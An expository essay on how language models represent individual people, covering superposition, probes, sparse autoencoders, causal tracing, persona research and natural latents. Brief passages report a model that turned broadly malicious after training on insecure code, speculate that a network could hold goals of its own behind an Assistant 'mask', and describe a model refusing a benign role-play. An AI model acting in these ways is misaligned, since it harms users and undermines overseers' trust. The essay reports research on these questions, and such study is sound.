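# How neural networks store knowledge of particular people, and whether it can be located

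## The question and the concepts it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from a very large number of examples. Nobody enters facts into it by hand, yet even a model of modest size can correctly complete "Barack Obama is married to" and similar sentences about many other public figures. It can also handle people who don't appear in its training text, such as a user who describes herself at the start of a conversation. How a network stores this knowledge is an open question. The knowledge may divide into a general model of people and a smaller set of quantities for each individual. If it does, researchers would like to know whether either part has a specific location in the network.

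To answer the question "Who is Barack Obama's wife?", a network has to treat "Barack" and "Obama" as the name of one man, connect "wife" with marriage, produce a person's name instead of a date, and link this man to Michelle Obama. Only that last link is useless for questions about other people. Marriage works the same way for other couples, who also tend to be close in age and often share a surname. Obama's nationality, profession and party fall in between, because they are facts about him but belong to categories that apply to everyone.

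One way to isolate the general part is to ask a question using an unfamiliar name, because anything the network still gets right doesn't depend on knowing the individual. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a study of neurons that respond to single named entities, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used this method to get a baseline for a model that knows nothing about the entity. They replaced the name in a question with a few names the model had never seen and averaged the log-probabilities it then gave the correct answer.

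### The hypothesis as a formula

The idea of a shared model plus individual quantities has a compact form:

person = average person + (shared directions of variation × this person's coordinates) + facts peculiar to this person

In symbols, with h(p) for the network's internal description of person p:

h(p) = μ + Σₖ cₖ(p) vₖ + r(p)

The average μ and the directions vₖ are the same for everyone. The coordinates cₖ(p) give person p's position along each direction, and the remainder r(p) holds what no shared direction captures. For Obama, the coordinates would represent that he is American, a politician, a Democrat and a man born in the 1960s, and the remainder would represent his connection to Michelle.

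The formula can fit any list of descriptions exactly, if each is a row of numbers, because a thousand people never need more than 999 directions. It becomes a claim about the world when the number of directions is far smaller than the number of people, and when directions fitted on some people also describe people left out of the fitting. That claim could fail in several ways. The LessWrong post *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* lists, among other candidates, a system with a separate subroutine for each human and a system with a latent space (a set of coordinates) for what kind of human wrote the text. If each human had a separate subroutine, μ and the vₖ would account for almost none of each person's description.

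The formula also omits the procedure a network needs to get from the description of a person to an answer. The procedure for "wife of" is part of the shared model too, though it is not a term in the sum.

### What happens inside a network

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. Whatever the network has learned about Obama is therefore always in the weights, but is in the activations only when an input makes it relevant.

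Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token a "residual stream". It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Layers affect one another only by reading from this sum and adding to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

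Each layer has two parts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update, for the vectors H of all the tokens together, as

H′ = H + Attention(H), and then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Attention moves information between tokens. In the Obama question, it has to carry information from the tokens of the name to the end of the sentence, where the answer begins. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It consists of many neurons, typically about four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a detector vector d and an output vector o. It computes one number from the stream h, a = φ(d · h), where φ is a simple nonlinear function, and adds a × o back to the stream. Such a neuron could in principle detect "this is Obama" and add a vector that later layers turn into "Michelle". Yona and colleagues report a neuron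 of roughly this sort.

Some knowledge of people doesn't depend on the network's layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that a token vector can travel along the residual stream to the output without passing through any layer, and that this path helps to store common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". That pairing is a very small fact about a person, and it would be stored in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

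### Directions, and how many fit

The formula's vₖ would be directions in the residual stream, where a direction is a fixed combination of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature (a recognisable property of the input) has its own direction and the activations are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The hypothesis about people has the same form, so it is a natural one to test on a transformer. A linear representation may still use many directions, and the descriptions of different people may use different ones.

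Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did nearly this decomposition with roles instead of real people. They told three chat models to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each model's answers to get a vector for every role. A role could yield two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-playing, so each model had between 377 and 463. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance. The leading direction, which runs from fantastical characters to ones resembling the default assistant, was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The third direction had little resemblance across the models, and Gemma's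 was almost at right angles to those of the other two.

An average plus a few shared directions can describe much of how a model varies from character to character. But 30% of the variance lies outside those directions, and that remainder probably matters much more for real people. A role such as "consultant" has no birthplace or spouse, whereas the facts people ask about a real person are often particular to that person.

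A network may learn about more people than it has neurons, and an experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggests how it could store them. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones as directions that were not quite at right angles, which caused some interference between them. They call this superposition. It suits individual people well, since any one person is absent from nearly every text. It also makes a person harder for researchers to locate, because a neuron that responds to Obama may also respond to several unrelated things, and the representation of Obama may be spread over many neurons.

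### Reading and intervening

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, such as a politician's party from the residual stream at the last token of the name. If the probe succeeds on politicians it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard warning that a probe may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it.

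Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a short list of active features drawn from a very long one:

a = φ(E h + e), and h ≈ D a + b

The matrix E and offset e turn h into a much longer list of numbers. Training pushes most of them to zero, and D adds up the directions for the few that remain. The result is again a constant plus directions multiplied by amounts. But here a direction can be active for only one person, and then the line between a shared direction and a fact peculiar to that person depends on how the researcher built the dictionary.

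These dictionaries are also less stable than their labels suggest. Ladner and Althoff attacked sparse autoencoders for five small models with paraphrases and compared the twenty most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list. It averaged between 0.37 and 0.78 across the models when one word was replaced by a synonym, and between 0.13 and 0.54 after a full rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that some of this change may come from the models rather than the autoencoders, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Still, a claim that some feature "is" a person needs to be checked across different wordings.

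Activation patching changes a network's activations instead of only reading them. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes a version called causal tracing, which has three runs. In the clean run, the network answers the Obama question normally. In the corrupted run, the researcher garbles the activations for the name, and the probability of "Michelle" falls sharply. In the last run, the name is still garbled, but the researcher restores the clean activations at one chosen layer. If the probability recovers, information that passes through that layer is enough to restore the answer. Removing or silencing units tests whether the network needs them. A network that stores a fact twice can still answer after losing either copy, so neither copy is necessary, though each may be sufficient. Both kinds of test establish results only for the inputs tested,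 which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) ties them to "a specified distribution".

Researchers can also transfer the difference between two runs to a third. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, replaced a named entity in a factual question with another, recorded how the activations halfway through the network changed, and added that change to a different question about the original entity. They then compared the effect on the answer's probabilities with the effect of actually replacing the name in the second question. Compared with predicting no effect, the transferred change reduced the error by 45% on a small Qwen model and 49% on a small Llama model. On Gemma the reduction was only 22%, but it rose to 58–68% when the researchers restored a start-of-text marker that the model normally receives.

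That looks like a description of the entity that can serve for several questions. But Chen and colleagues also separated the part of the shift common to both questions from the part that favoured each question's own answer. On the small models, in plain text, the transfer mainly reproduced the common part. On the Llama model that did best overall, the error in the question-specific part grew by 11%. (Their entities include software packages, so the result concerns named things generally.) A model may well use separate steps to identify the person under discussion and to select which fact about him to produce.

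### Stored people and people met in a prompt

Obama is a stored person because training on text about him has changed the network's weights. Other people appear only in the prompt, the text the network receives before it answers. Suppose a user writes that her colleague Ines Varga is married to a cellist called Tomas, and later asks for the name of Ines's husband. The network can answer because attention can bring "Tomas" forward from the earlier sentence. It could not answer without that sentence, whereas the question about Obama needs only his name.

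This difference changes what there is to locate. Everything specific to Ines Varga is in the activations, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless an outside system saves the text. The weights contain nothing specific to her, though their general knowledge of colleagues, cellists and marriages applies to her. Researchers can therefore use people who appear only in a prompt to look for the shared model, but they have to study people stored in the weights to find weights specific to one individual.

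The two kinds can mix. If a prompt states that Obama is married to somebody else, the network has both a memorised answer and one supplied by the prompt. In their review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues cite findings that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) favour memorised answers and others favour answers from the prompt, and that researchers can shift the balance by rescaling the heads. The roles in Lu and colleagues' experiment are also mixed, since the prompt assigns the role but how the network plays a pirate comes from training.

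### Three meanings of "located"

The claim that a network's knowledge of Obama's marriage is "localised" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about localisation comes from confusing them. The terms below are recent and not yet standard.

Representational localisation means that a researcher can recover the knowledge from a small set of units, using a stated method, on cases not used to fit that method. If a probe on ten neurons can identify which politicians are Democrats, the information can be decoded from those ten neurons. But the same information may also be available in many other places. To show that it is mainly in those ten, they would have to do better than other sets of ten, or than all the remaining neurons.

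Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes how the network expresses the knowledge while leaving its other knowledge and abilities largely intact. For example, silencing a few neurons might leave the network unable to answer questions about Michelle Obama but still able to write fluent English and name other presidents' wives. Researchers who claim causal localisation have to state what the intervention was and whether it tested necessity or sufficiency.

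Editable localisation means that updating only a small region of the network's weights changes the knowledge as intended. If the edit changes a person's spouse, for example, the network should name the new spouse however the question is phrased, and its answers about other marriages should stay the same. Success shows that the region can control the answer. To show that the region is better suited to the edit than others, a researcher must try the same procedure, with an update of the same size, on other regions.

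Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A probe might read a person's likely sex off the first name at a layer where that information is represented but plays no part in the answer. Patching finds where information passes while the network runs, but the weights that produced it may be in an earlier layer. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact at a later point and leaving the original intact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for such experiments, cites a 2023 result that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies.

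Causal tracing can locate the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*'s example, the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a sentence about an iconic structure. Rewording also moved the traced layer for a fact about the Space Needle from 18 to 14. These few examples are all about landmarks and don't show that every fact varies this much, but they do show that a claim like "the fact is at layer 16" is incomplete without the prompts used to locate it.

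A localisation claim must also specify which units it counts and how many the knowledge may occupy. If the limit is the whole network, all knowledge is localised. Smaller limits are hard to compare because "one" unit can mean very different amounts. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and an MLP with four times as many neurons, one neuron has 8,192 input and output weights. A rank-one update, the simplest kind of change to a whole weight matrix, takes 20,480 numbers to specify and can alter all 67 million entries of the matrix. One direction in the residual stream counts as a single unit but may involve every dimension. A shared model of people could therefore occupy only a few directions but involve neurons across the whole network, while the facts about one man might be stored in a few neurons and along no direction used for anyone else.

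## Arguments for and against a shared model of people

Language models learn from text by millions of writers, and to predict a text well, a model has to continue it roughly as its writer would. The LessWrong post on multi-human imitators lists several algorithms that a network might learn for this. Its two authors call the list speculation from less than an hour's thought, and they expect each entry to be wrong as stated. The list is still useful because the algorithms differ in how much they reuse from one person to the next, so the network's behaviour when imitating people unlike anyone in the training text would depend on which algorithm it had learned.

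### Separate routines, a space of people, or a general reasoner

A network with separate routines infers from the prompt which human (or subculture) wrote it, then runs a routine used only for that human. According to the post, such a network would interpolate between the humans it has stored, so its output would still look like that of a typical human. It would have no representation of "Buddhist" apart from its routines for particular Buddhists. If a writer had a combination of beliefs that no writer in the training data had, the network would run the nearest routine or a blend of several, and its output would probably not reflect one of the beliefs.

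A network with a latent space instead estimates what kind of person wrote the prompt and represents that estimate as a position in a space of possible people. The position determines which beliefs, knowledge and attitudes the network attributes to the writer. The formula in the previous section, with its coordinates cₖ(p), is the simplest version of this. The post makes no prediction about how such a network handles new combinations of traits, but the geometry implies one. A new combination is a new point in the space, and the network can handle it if each trait has its own direction and the later layers respond sensibly at that point. They are least likely to do so at points far from every writer in the training data.

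A general reasoner has one large body of knowledge about the world and uses it to infer what a particular writer knows and believes. The post's example is a Zen Buddhist Trump supporter, where every Trump supporter in the training text was Christian. A general reasoner could work out what the two commitments imply together and write something realistic. The post also describes a variant with a single idealised reasoner plus memorised limitations for various groups of people. This variant replaces the average person in the formula with an ideal one.

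These algorithms can coexist. A network might have something like a routine for Shakespeare, whose text it has seen many times, and only a few coordinates for the author of a single forum comment. The post is also about people as writers, whereas a question about Obama's wife is about him as a subject. A model needs both kinds of knowledge to continue one of his speeches, but it could store his writing style and facts about his marriage in different places.

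*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) presents a broader version of the separate-storage view, in which a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If this is right, rarity should hurt language models more than it hurts humans, for example in a game of chess with slightly altered rules. The analogous prediction about knowledge of people is that models do badly with unusual people. How well the theory supports separate storage depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If two people count as similar because they share a profession and a country, the network needs a representation of professions and countries that works for both of them, which is already part of a shared model.

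### What sharing saves

Suppose a network has to store 40 traits for each of 10,000 people. Separate storage takes

10,000 × 40 = 400,000 values

If the traits vary together closely enough that five directions describe everyone, the network can store one average person, the five directions and five coordinates for each person:

40 + (5 × 40) + (10,000 × 5) = 50,240 values

That is about an eighth as many values. Each additional person requires 5 values instead of 40, so even counting the 240 shared values, the total is smaller once there are seven people. The saving depends on correlations among the people themselves, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to specify when the world contains such a common summary.

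The example assumes that five directions describe everyone exactly, and the saving shrinks quickly if they don't. Suppose the five directions capture only 70% of the variance, the same share as in Lu and colleagues' experiment with roles. Suppose also that each trait takes 8 bits to store separately, or 320 bits for all 40. A network that must reproduce every trait to the same precision then has to store the other 30% person by person. If the traits are normally distributed, with the variance spread evenly within the five directions and within the rest, even an ideal code saves only about 21 of the 320 bits. Storing just the five coordinates would save 280 bits, but almost every trait would be somewhat wrong. Compression is therefore a good argument for sharing when rough answers are enough, as when a model predicts a stranger's politics, but a weak one when answers must be exact.

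For independent facts it isn't an argument at all. A birthday can fall on any of 365 days, so it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, to specify. Ten thousand birthdays take about 85,000 bits, and knowing 9,999 of them leaves the last one just as uncertain as before. If all 40 traits were independent in this way, the network would need 40 directions and 40 coordinates for each person, for a total of 401,640 values. That is slightly more than separate storage. The network can still share the knowledge that a birthday is a day and a month. It can also guess a birth year to some extent, because a person who held office in the 1990s was probably not born in the 1980s. But the day itself has to be stored for each person. (Researchers who train networks on synthetic biographies can decide in advance which facts are independent.)

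The compression argument also assumes that the network is short of space. Even a small language model today has billions of weights, so 400,000 values about people would take up very little of it. The network could store them separately, so the case for sharing needs a reason other than saving space.

### Estimating a person from little evidence

A better reason for sharing is that it improves guesses about people who appear in only a few texts. Suppose each person has a true score on some trait, and that across the population these scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each text about a person gives a noisy reading of the score, with a noise variance of 4. If n readings for one person average 3, the best estimate of the true score is

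estimate = 3 × 1 / (1 + 4/n) = 3 × n / (n + 4)

With 2 readings the estimate is 1.0, and with 40 it is about 2.7. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate combines the person's own data with what is known about everyone else. The less data there is about the person, the closer the estimate stays to the population mean.

With 2 readings, a network that used their average as its estimate would have an expected squared error of 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the readings and guessing 0 for everyone. Partial pooling reduces the error to 0.67. With 40 readings, the plain average has an error of 0.1 and the pooled estimate 0.09, so pooling makes little difference. Because training rewards a network for predicting text it has mostly not seen before, training should favour some kind of pooling for obscure people even if the network has plenty of space.

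If networks pool information across people, they should pull obscure people towards the typical person. A network with useful coordinates would pull an obscure Norwegian skier towards other Norwegian skiers rather than towards the average of all humans. Its errors would then be systematic. For example, it would attribute the party's view to an obscure politician who disagrees with his party on some issue, and this error should fade as the number of texts about him grows. A network that stored people separately and didn't pool would be more likely to make scattered errors, or to confuse him with someone who has a similar name. To distinguish the two kinds of network, a researcher would need to test them on atypical people at several levels of fame.

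The pull toward typical answers can look much stronger in a model's answers than in its probabilities. Suppose 70% of the members of a parliament are lawyers. A network with no other information about an obscure member should give "lawyer" a probability of 70%. But if it always outputs its most likely answer, it will answer "lawyer" for every such member. Pooling gives no such default for birthdays, since no day is much more common than any other.

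### Unlikely combinations of traits

The nearest evidence comes from characters described in a prompt rather than obscure people stored in the weights. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used American survey data to build characters with one demographic label and one opinion. They called a character incongruous if people with that label are less likely to hold that opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. Six models based on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 wrote statements in each character's voice, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. The statements supported the assigned side 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous characters than for congruous ones.

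The gap was widest in politics, at 92.5% against 75.9%. When the prompt gave the opinion without any label, the figure was 91.6%, so the unexpected label lowered it. Partial pooling can't justify this pull, because the prompt stated the opinion outright and left nothing to guess. The models did take the assigned side about three times in four, but that isn't strong evidence that they can build new kinds of people, since such combinations are common. By Liu and colleagues' count, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

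*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight newer models much more detailed characters. Each of the 1,144 characters had 26 attributes, including age, occupation, politics and personality, and every model answered a 44-question personality test as each character. The paper then estimated how many dimensions the answers vary in locally, from how fast the number of neighbours around each set of answers grows with distance. (On a line, doubling the distance doubles the neighbours, while on a plane it quadruples them.) The answers of 2,058 real people had a local dimension of 14.4, while those of seven of the eight models had one between 4.6 and 7.3. The eighth model reached 22.3, but its answers largely didn't reflect the personalities it was given and were mostly unlike those of any human.

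A handful of dimensions fits the compression argument, but the prompts could also explain it, because they had already assigned each character a level on the five personality traits that the test measures. A model that simply turned those levels into answers would produce about five dimensions even if it had learned nothing about how people vary. Human answers also reflect moods and careless mistakes, which add dimensions. The number also changed with the task. On moral dilemmas, the same eight models gave answers with local dimensions between 15 and 45, and CoSER-Llama-8B, which had tied for the lowest on personality, had the highest.

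The same experiment suggests that models pull characters towards a type rather than towards the overall average person. Xiao and colleagues compared characters assigned a high level of a trait with characters assigned a low level, and divided the gap between the groups by the spread within them. For the five models that followed their assigned levels most closely, the result was between 7.7 and 13.7. It would be about 4 for people picked from the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait. The models pushed the two groups apart and removed most of the variation within each.

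One model, HER-32B, refused to play a neurotic and disagreeable accountant with no education, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. The missing education is a fair objection, but the model also wrote that such a temperament might not suit "a stable accounting career". A network made only of separate routines might have no routine for this man, but it would have no basis for calling the profile contradictory. The refusal relies on a general expectation about which personalities go with which jobs. This is a single case, though, and the same model sometimes refused on safety grounds to play characters with intellectual disabilities, so a trained habit of refusing may have contributed.

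*The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) tests whether such expectations match real people. Three models filled in a personality inventory while playing characters with each of six traits set to high, low or unspecified. The paper compares the correlations between traits in their answers with those among real respondents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two sets of correlations matched at 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B. Human populations from different regions matched one another at 0.56, so even people share the same pattern of correlations only in part.

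This comparison is limited because the prompts set the traits independently. A model that followed the prompts perfectly would show almost no correlations among those traits, however much it had learned about people. Feng and colleagues' other analysis is more informative because it measures how the remaining five traits change when one does. When the models played characters low on a trait, the pattern of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the human pattern in all three models. For characters high on a trait, the similarity dropped to −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, about zero for Llama and −0.11 for DeepSeek. So changing one trait does change the others, which would not happen if each trait had its own separate setting, but the changes only partly resemble those in real people.

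A latent space has a further difficulty with traits that point against each other. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) considers adding two trait vectors to a network's activations h:

h(λ) = h + vᵢ + λvⱼ

It proves, under some assumptions about how the vectors express their traits, that no value of λ fully expresses both traits if their directions have a negative dot product. For example, take two directions of length 1 with a dot product of −0.5. Adding one unit of each leaves both traits at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Setting λ to 2 raises trait j to 1.5 but reduces trait i to 0.

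However, the proof keeps vᵢ at a fixed strength. In this example, doubling both vectors brings each trait to exactly 1. A latent space can therefore reach an unusual combination of traits, but only by moving further from the activations that training usually produces, where the later layers may not respond as intended. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested two models and found that some pairs of trait vectors cancel, but only when the models express both traits mainly under steering. Pairs of traits that the models already express by default always reinforced each other.

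On the whole, these results fit a latent space with strong types better than they fit a general reasoner, which should have no trouble with a hawkish liberal or a bad-tempered accountant. But few of the models tested are near the current frontier, and larger ones may reason about characters better.

### Reusing a model of humans

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different argument for sharing. He considers a network trained on human answers to questions about the world. The network could answer from its own model of the world or predict what a human would say. The two methods give the same answers except where humans are wrong.

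In his illustration, the model of the world takes about a trillion bits in either case. Translating it directly into plain language takes another 10,000 bits. But the model of the world already includes humans who use language, and reading off their answers takes only 1,000. If training favours simpler solutions, it will favour the human answers, mistakes included. (The numbers are invented to make the argument concrete.)

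Christiano also puts the point in terms of parameters. Let f, with parameters θ₁, be the correct way to answer questions, and let H, with parameters θ₂, be a human who has learned to approximate it. A network that predicts human behaviour in general needs θ₂ anyway. It can then use H to answer questions with almost no extra parameters, whereas learning θ₁ too would take more. Much of the information in θ₁ must already be in θ₂, because the human learned to imitate f, but he sees no clear way to store both in roughly the space θ₂ takes up alone.

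This is an argument for reusing one model of a human across several tasks. There may be similar reuse across people, as with the shared procedure for "wife of". Christiano's argument doesn't establish that, because it involves a single human with a single set of parameters and doesn't require two humans to share any parameters.

He also doubts that a network must model humans in the way the argument suggests. One remedy he proposed depends on the network testing many possible human models during training and finding that few fit, which he points out might never happen. If the training data included brain scans that revealed θ₂ a few bits at a time, for example, the network could fill in most of θ₂ directly, before it could predict behaviour well. It would end up with a detailed copy of one human and no model of how humans vary, which is close to the separate routines in the LessWrong post.

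Ordinary text about famous people may work a little like those scans. An encyclopedia article states a politician's birthday, spouse and offices, so a network can memorise them one at a time without learning what politicians have in common. An anonymous forum post states almost nothing about its author, and the network has to infer the rest from what it knows about people in general. If so, the network would rely on a shared model more for strangers than for celebrities, much as partial pooling predicts. Christiano describes his notes on this as very much work in progress.

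### The persona selection model

The most developed account of reuse concerns the character that a chatbot plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training as a chatbot selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Their reasoning is similar to Christiano's. Training on text already produces flexible machinery for simulating people with goals, and some helpful person could show most of the behaviour that developers want from a chatbot. Adapting the existing machinery should therefore be easier than learning new machinery.

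Two findings bear directly on whether traits go together inside a network. Training a model to write insecure code in simple programming tasks can lead it to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. In both cases, training one habit also changed others, as would be expected if the network had inferred what kind of person has that habit.

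Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this view, in which further training works like updating on evidence about who is speaking. For a prompt x, an answer y and a kind of character k, the update would be

P(k | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, k) × P(k | x)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially gives a malicious programmer a probability of 1% and an honest one 99%. If the malicious programmer would add an unrequested security flaw 80% of the time and the honest one 1% of the time, one such flaw raises the probability of malice to about 45%. If the prompt had asked for the flaw, both programmers would probably supply it, so the probability would barely change. This matches experiments in which models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that request it, do not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues nevertheless consider the strict version somewhat too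 strong, partly because chatbot training also creates some features that the original model lacks.

Marks and colleagues also report that the Assistant's traits can carry over when the model writes as someone else. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. In one case, the coin selected the preferred task in 88% of the model's continuations and the other task in 1%. Across 50 variants, the model consistently favoured the preferred task, while the version from before chatbot training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Completely separate routines for the user and the Assistant would not obviously produce this result. But Marks and colleagues note that several explanations fit, including a change to the preferences of the network as a whole.

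They say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their model explains. At one extreme, the network could be a neutral simulator, with every goal belonging to a character. At the other, it could have goals of its own and use the Assistant only as a mask. They don't think current evidence settles the question, and they expect that much heavier chatbot training could teach a network behaviour that doesn't come from any character. They also warn that features reused from earlier training may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

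Even if the persona selection model is right, it doesn't specify what a character is inside the network. A character could be a point in a latent space or the output of a general reasoner, and the "persona submodules" that Marks and colleagues describe would fit either. They argue that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of him. That model would have to include his opinions and way of speaking, but the network could store his wife's name elsewhere.

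## Locality in the world and locality in the network

Obama's memories and opinions are inside one skull, and they affect the rest of the world only through what he says, writes and does. A network trained on text has only the words that he and others wrote down. If everything he does has a common source in the world, a model that copies the structure of the world should have a common source for it too. This may be a reason to expect the network to store its knowledge of him in one separable part.

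The same reasoning applies to objects of any kind. Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, treats an abstraction as the information about a thing that is still relevant to variables far away from it. The state of one of Obama's brain cells matters to the cells next to it. In another city, what matters about him is mostly his office, his opinions and the people he knows. (The boundary leaks a little, because speechwriters draft many of the words that appear under a president's name.)

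### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this idea precise. They ask when two models that make the same predictions must also share a concept. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

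redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another that is well separated from it. Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so a single part leaves a little uncertainty about Λ.

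Suppose Λ is natural, and M is any other variable that makes the two parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that M then determines Λ. M must contain everything the parts have in common, which includes Λ because Λ can be recovered from either part. The converse also holds. X₁ and X₂ each trivially make the two parts independent, so a latent that every such variable determines must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

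The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, takes the median result, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

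### People in general and one person in particular

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins, but the conditions can also be tried on people. Individual people are too small to be the parts, because nobody could learn from one person that about a tenth of people are left-handed. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a companion post on the forum LessWrong, handles the same problem for dogs, any one of which might have three legs, by using large random sets of dogs as the parts. A random set of 10,000 people would give the share of left-handers to within about 0.3 percentage points, and a second set would give nearly the same answer.

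The latent that such sets share is the general statistics of people, including the average μ and the directions vₖ from the formula at the start. If the theorem applies, any model whose latents fully explain what one large group of people reveals about another must contain those statistics in some form. This is a better argument for a shared model than the argument that sharing saves space, because it holds regardless of the network's capacity.

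Mediation is less secure, because the two sets can have something in common that no general statistic captures, as when Barack Obama is in one and Michelle Obama is in the other. The companion post notes the same problem with closely related dogs and chooses sets that avoid such pairs. Doing the same with people would exclude marriages, friendships and rivalries, which are much of what people ask about public figures.

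For one person, the parts would be episodes. The companion post uses the example of a chair, whose shape can be observed at any time. That shape links the chair's positions at widely separated times. Obama's native language, profession and way of speaking are a little like the chair's shape. Three short remarks by him would be too few to reveal them, just as three flips don't reveal a coin's bias. But if 500 documents about him were split randomly in half, either half would probably be enough.

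Whether a fact is redundant depends on how often documents mention it. Suppose one document in 100 mentions the name of Obama's wife. A half containing 250 documents then lacks the name about 8% of the time, so the name is nearly redundant. If only one document in 1,000 mentions a childhood pet, a half lacks the pet 78% of the time. The pet is as specific to Obama as his marriage is, but it is not part of a natural latent over those halves, so the theorem gives no reason to expect every good model of him to include it.

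Episodes of one life also depend on one another. A promise in one speech explains a decision two years later, and speeches from the same week respond to the same news. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system with two components, one that almost certainly stays the same over some period and one that is scrambled over that period. The first component is then approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. For a person, what stays the same depends on the period. Over an afternoon it might include his mood, over a year his job, and over a lifetime little more than his birthplace and some of his temperament. One man would therefore have several latents, and there is no obvious reason to call one of them "Obama".

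The theory doesn't yet explain how the latent for one person builds on the latent for people in general. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a post that introduces this work, counts both "balls in general" and "this ball in particular" as latents, since an observer has to infer both from raw sensations. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, by the same writer, calls for more careful treatment of categories and instances, and proposes dogs in general and a fictitious dog called Fido as test cases.

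A larger gap remains between the theorem and any claim about location, because the theorem establishes that one model's variables determine the other's, but not how. Suppose Obama has the value a on some trait and Merkel has b, and a network stores a + b in one unit and a − b in another. The two units together determine both values exactly, but each unit depends on both people's values. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares reading a neural network to reading a compressed file, where the contents are all present but hard to pick out.

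Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a network might represent natural latents more directly if it has a bottleneck between input and prediction. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one part that keeps everything relevant to the other, so such a network should tend to compute it. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. If they are right, the best places to look for a network's representation of a person would be narrow points in the computation, such as the vector at the last token of a name.

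### Why a good predictor may not keep people separate

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of language models as predictors, argues that larger models are unlikely to simulate only the author of a text, because human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment and what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. This raises a problem for any self-contained model of a person, since a model of Obama that contained only Obama would have nothing for him to respond to.

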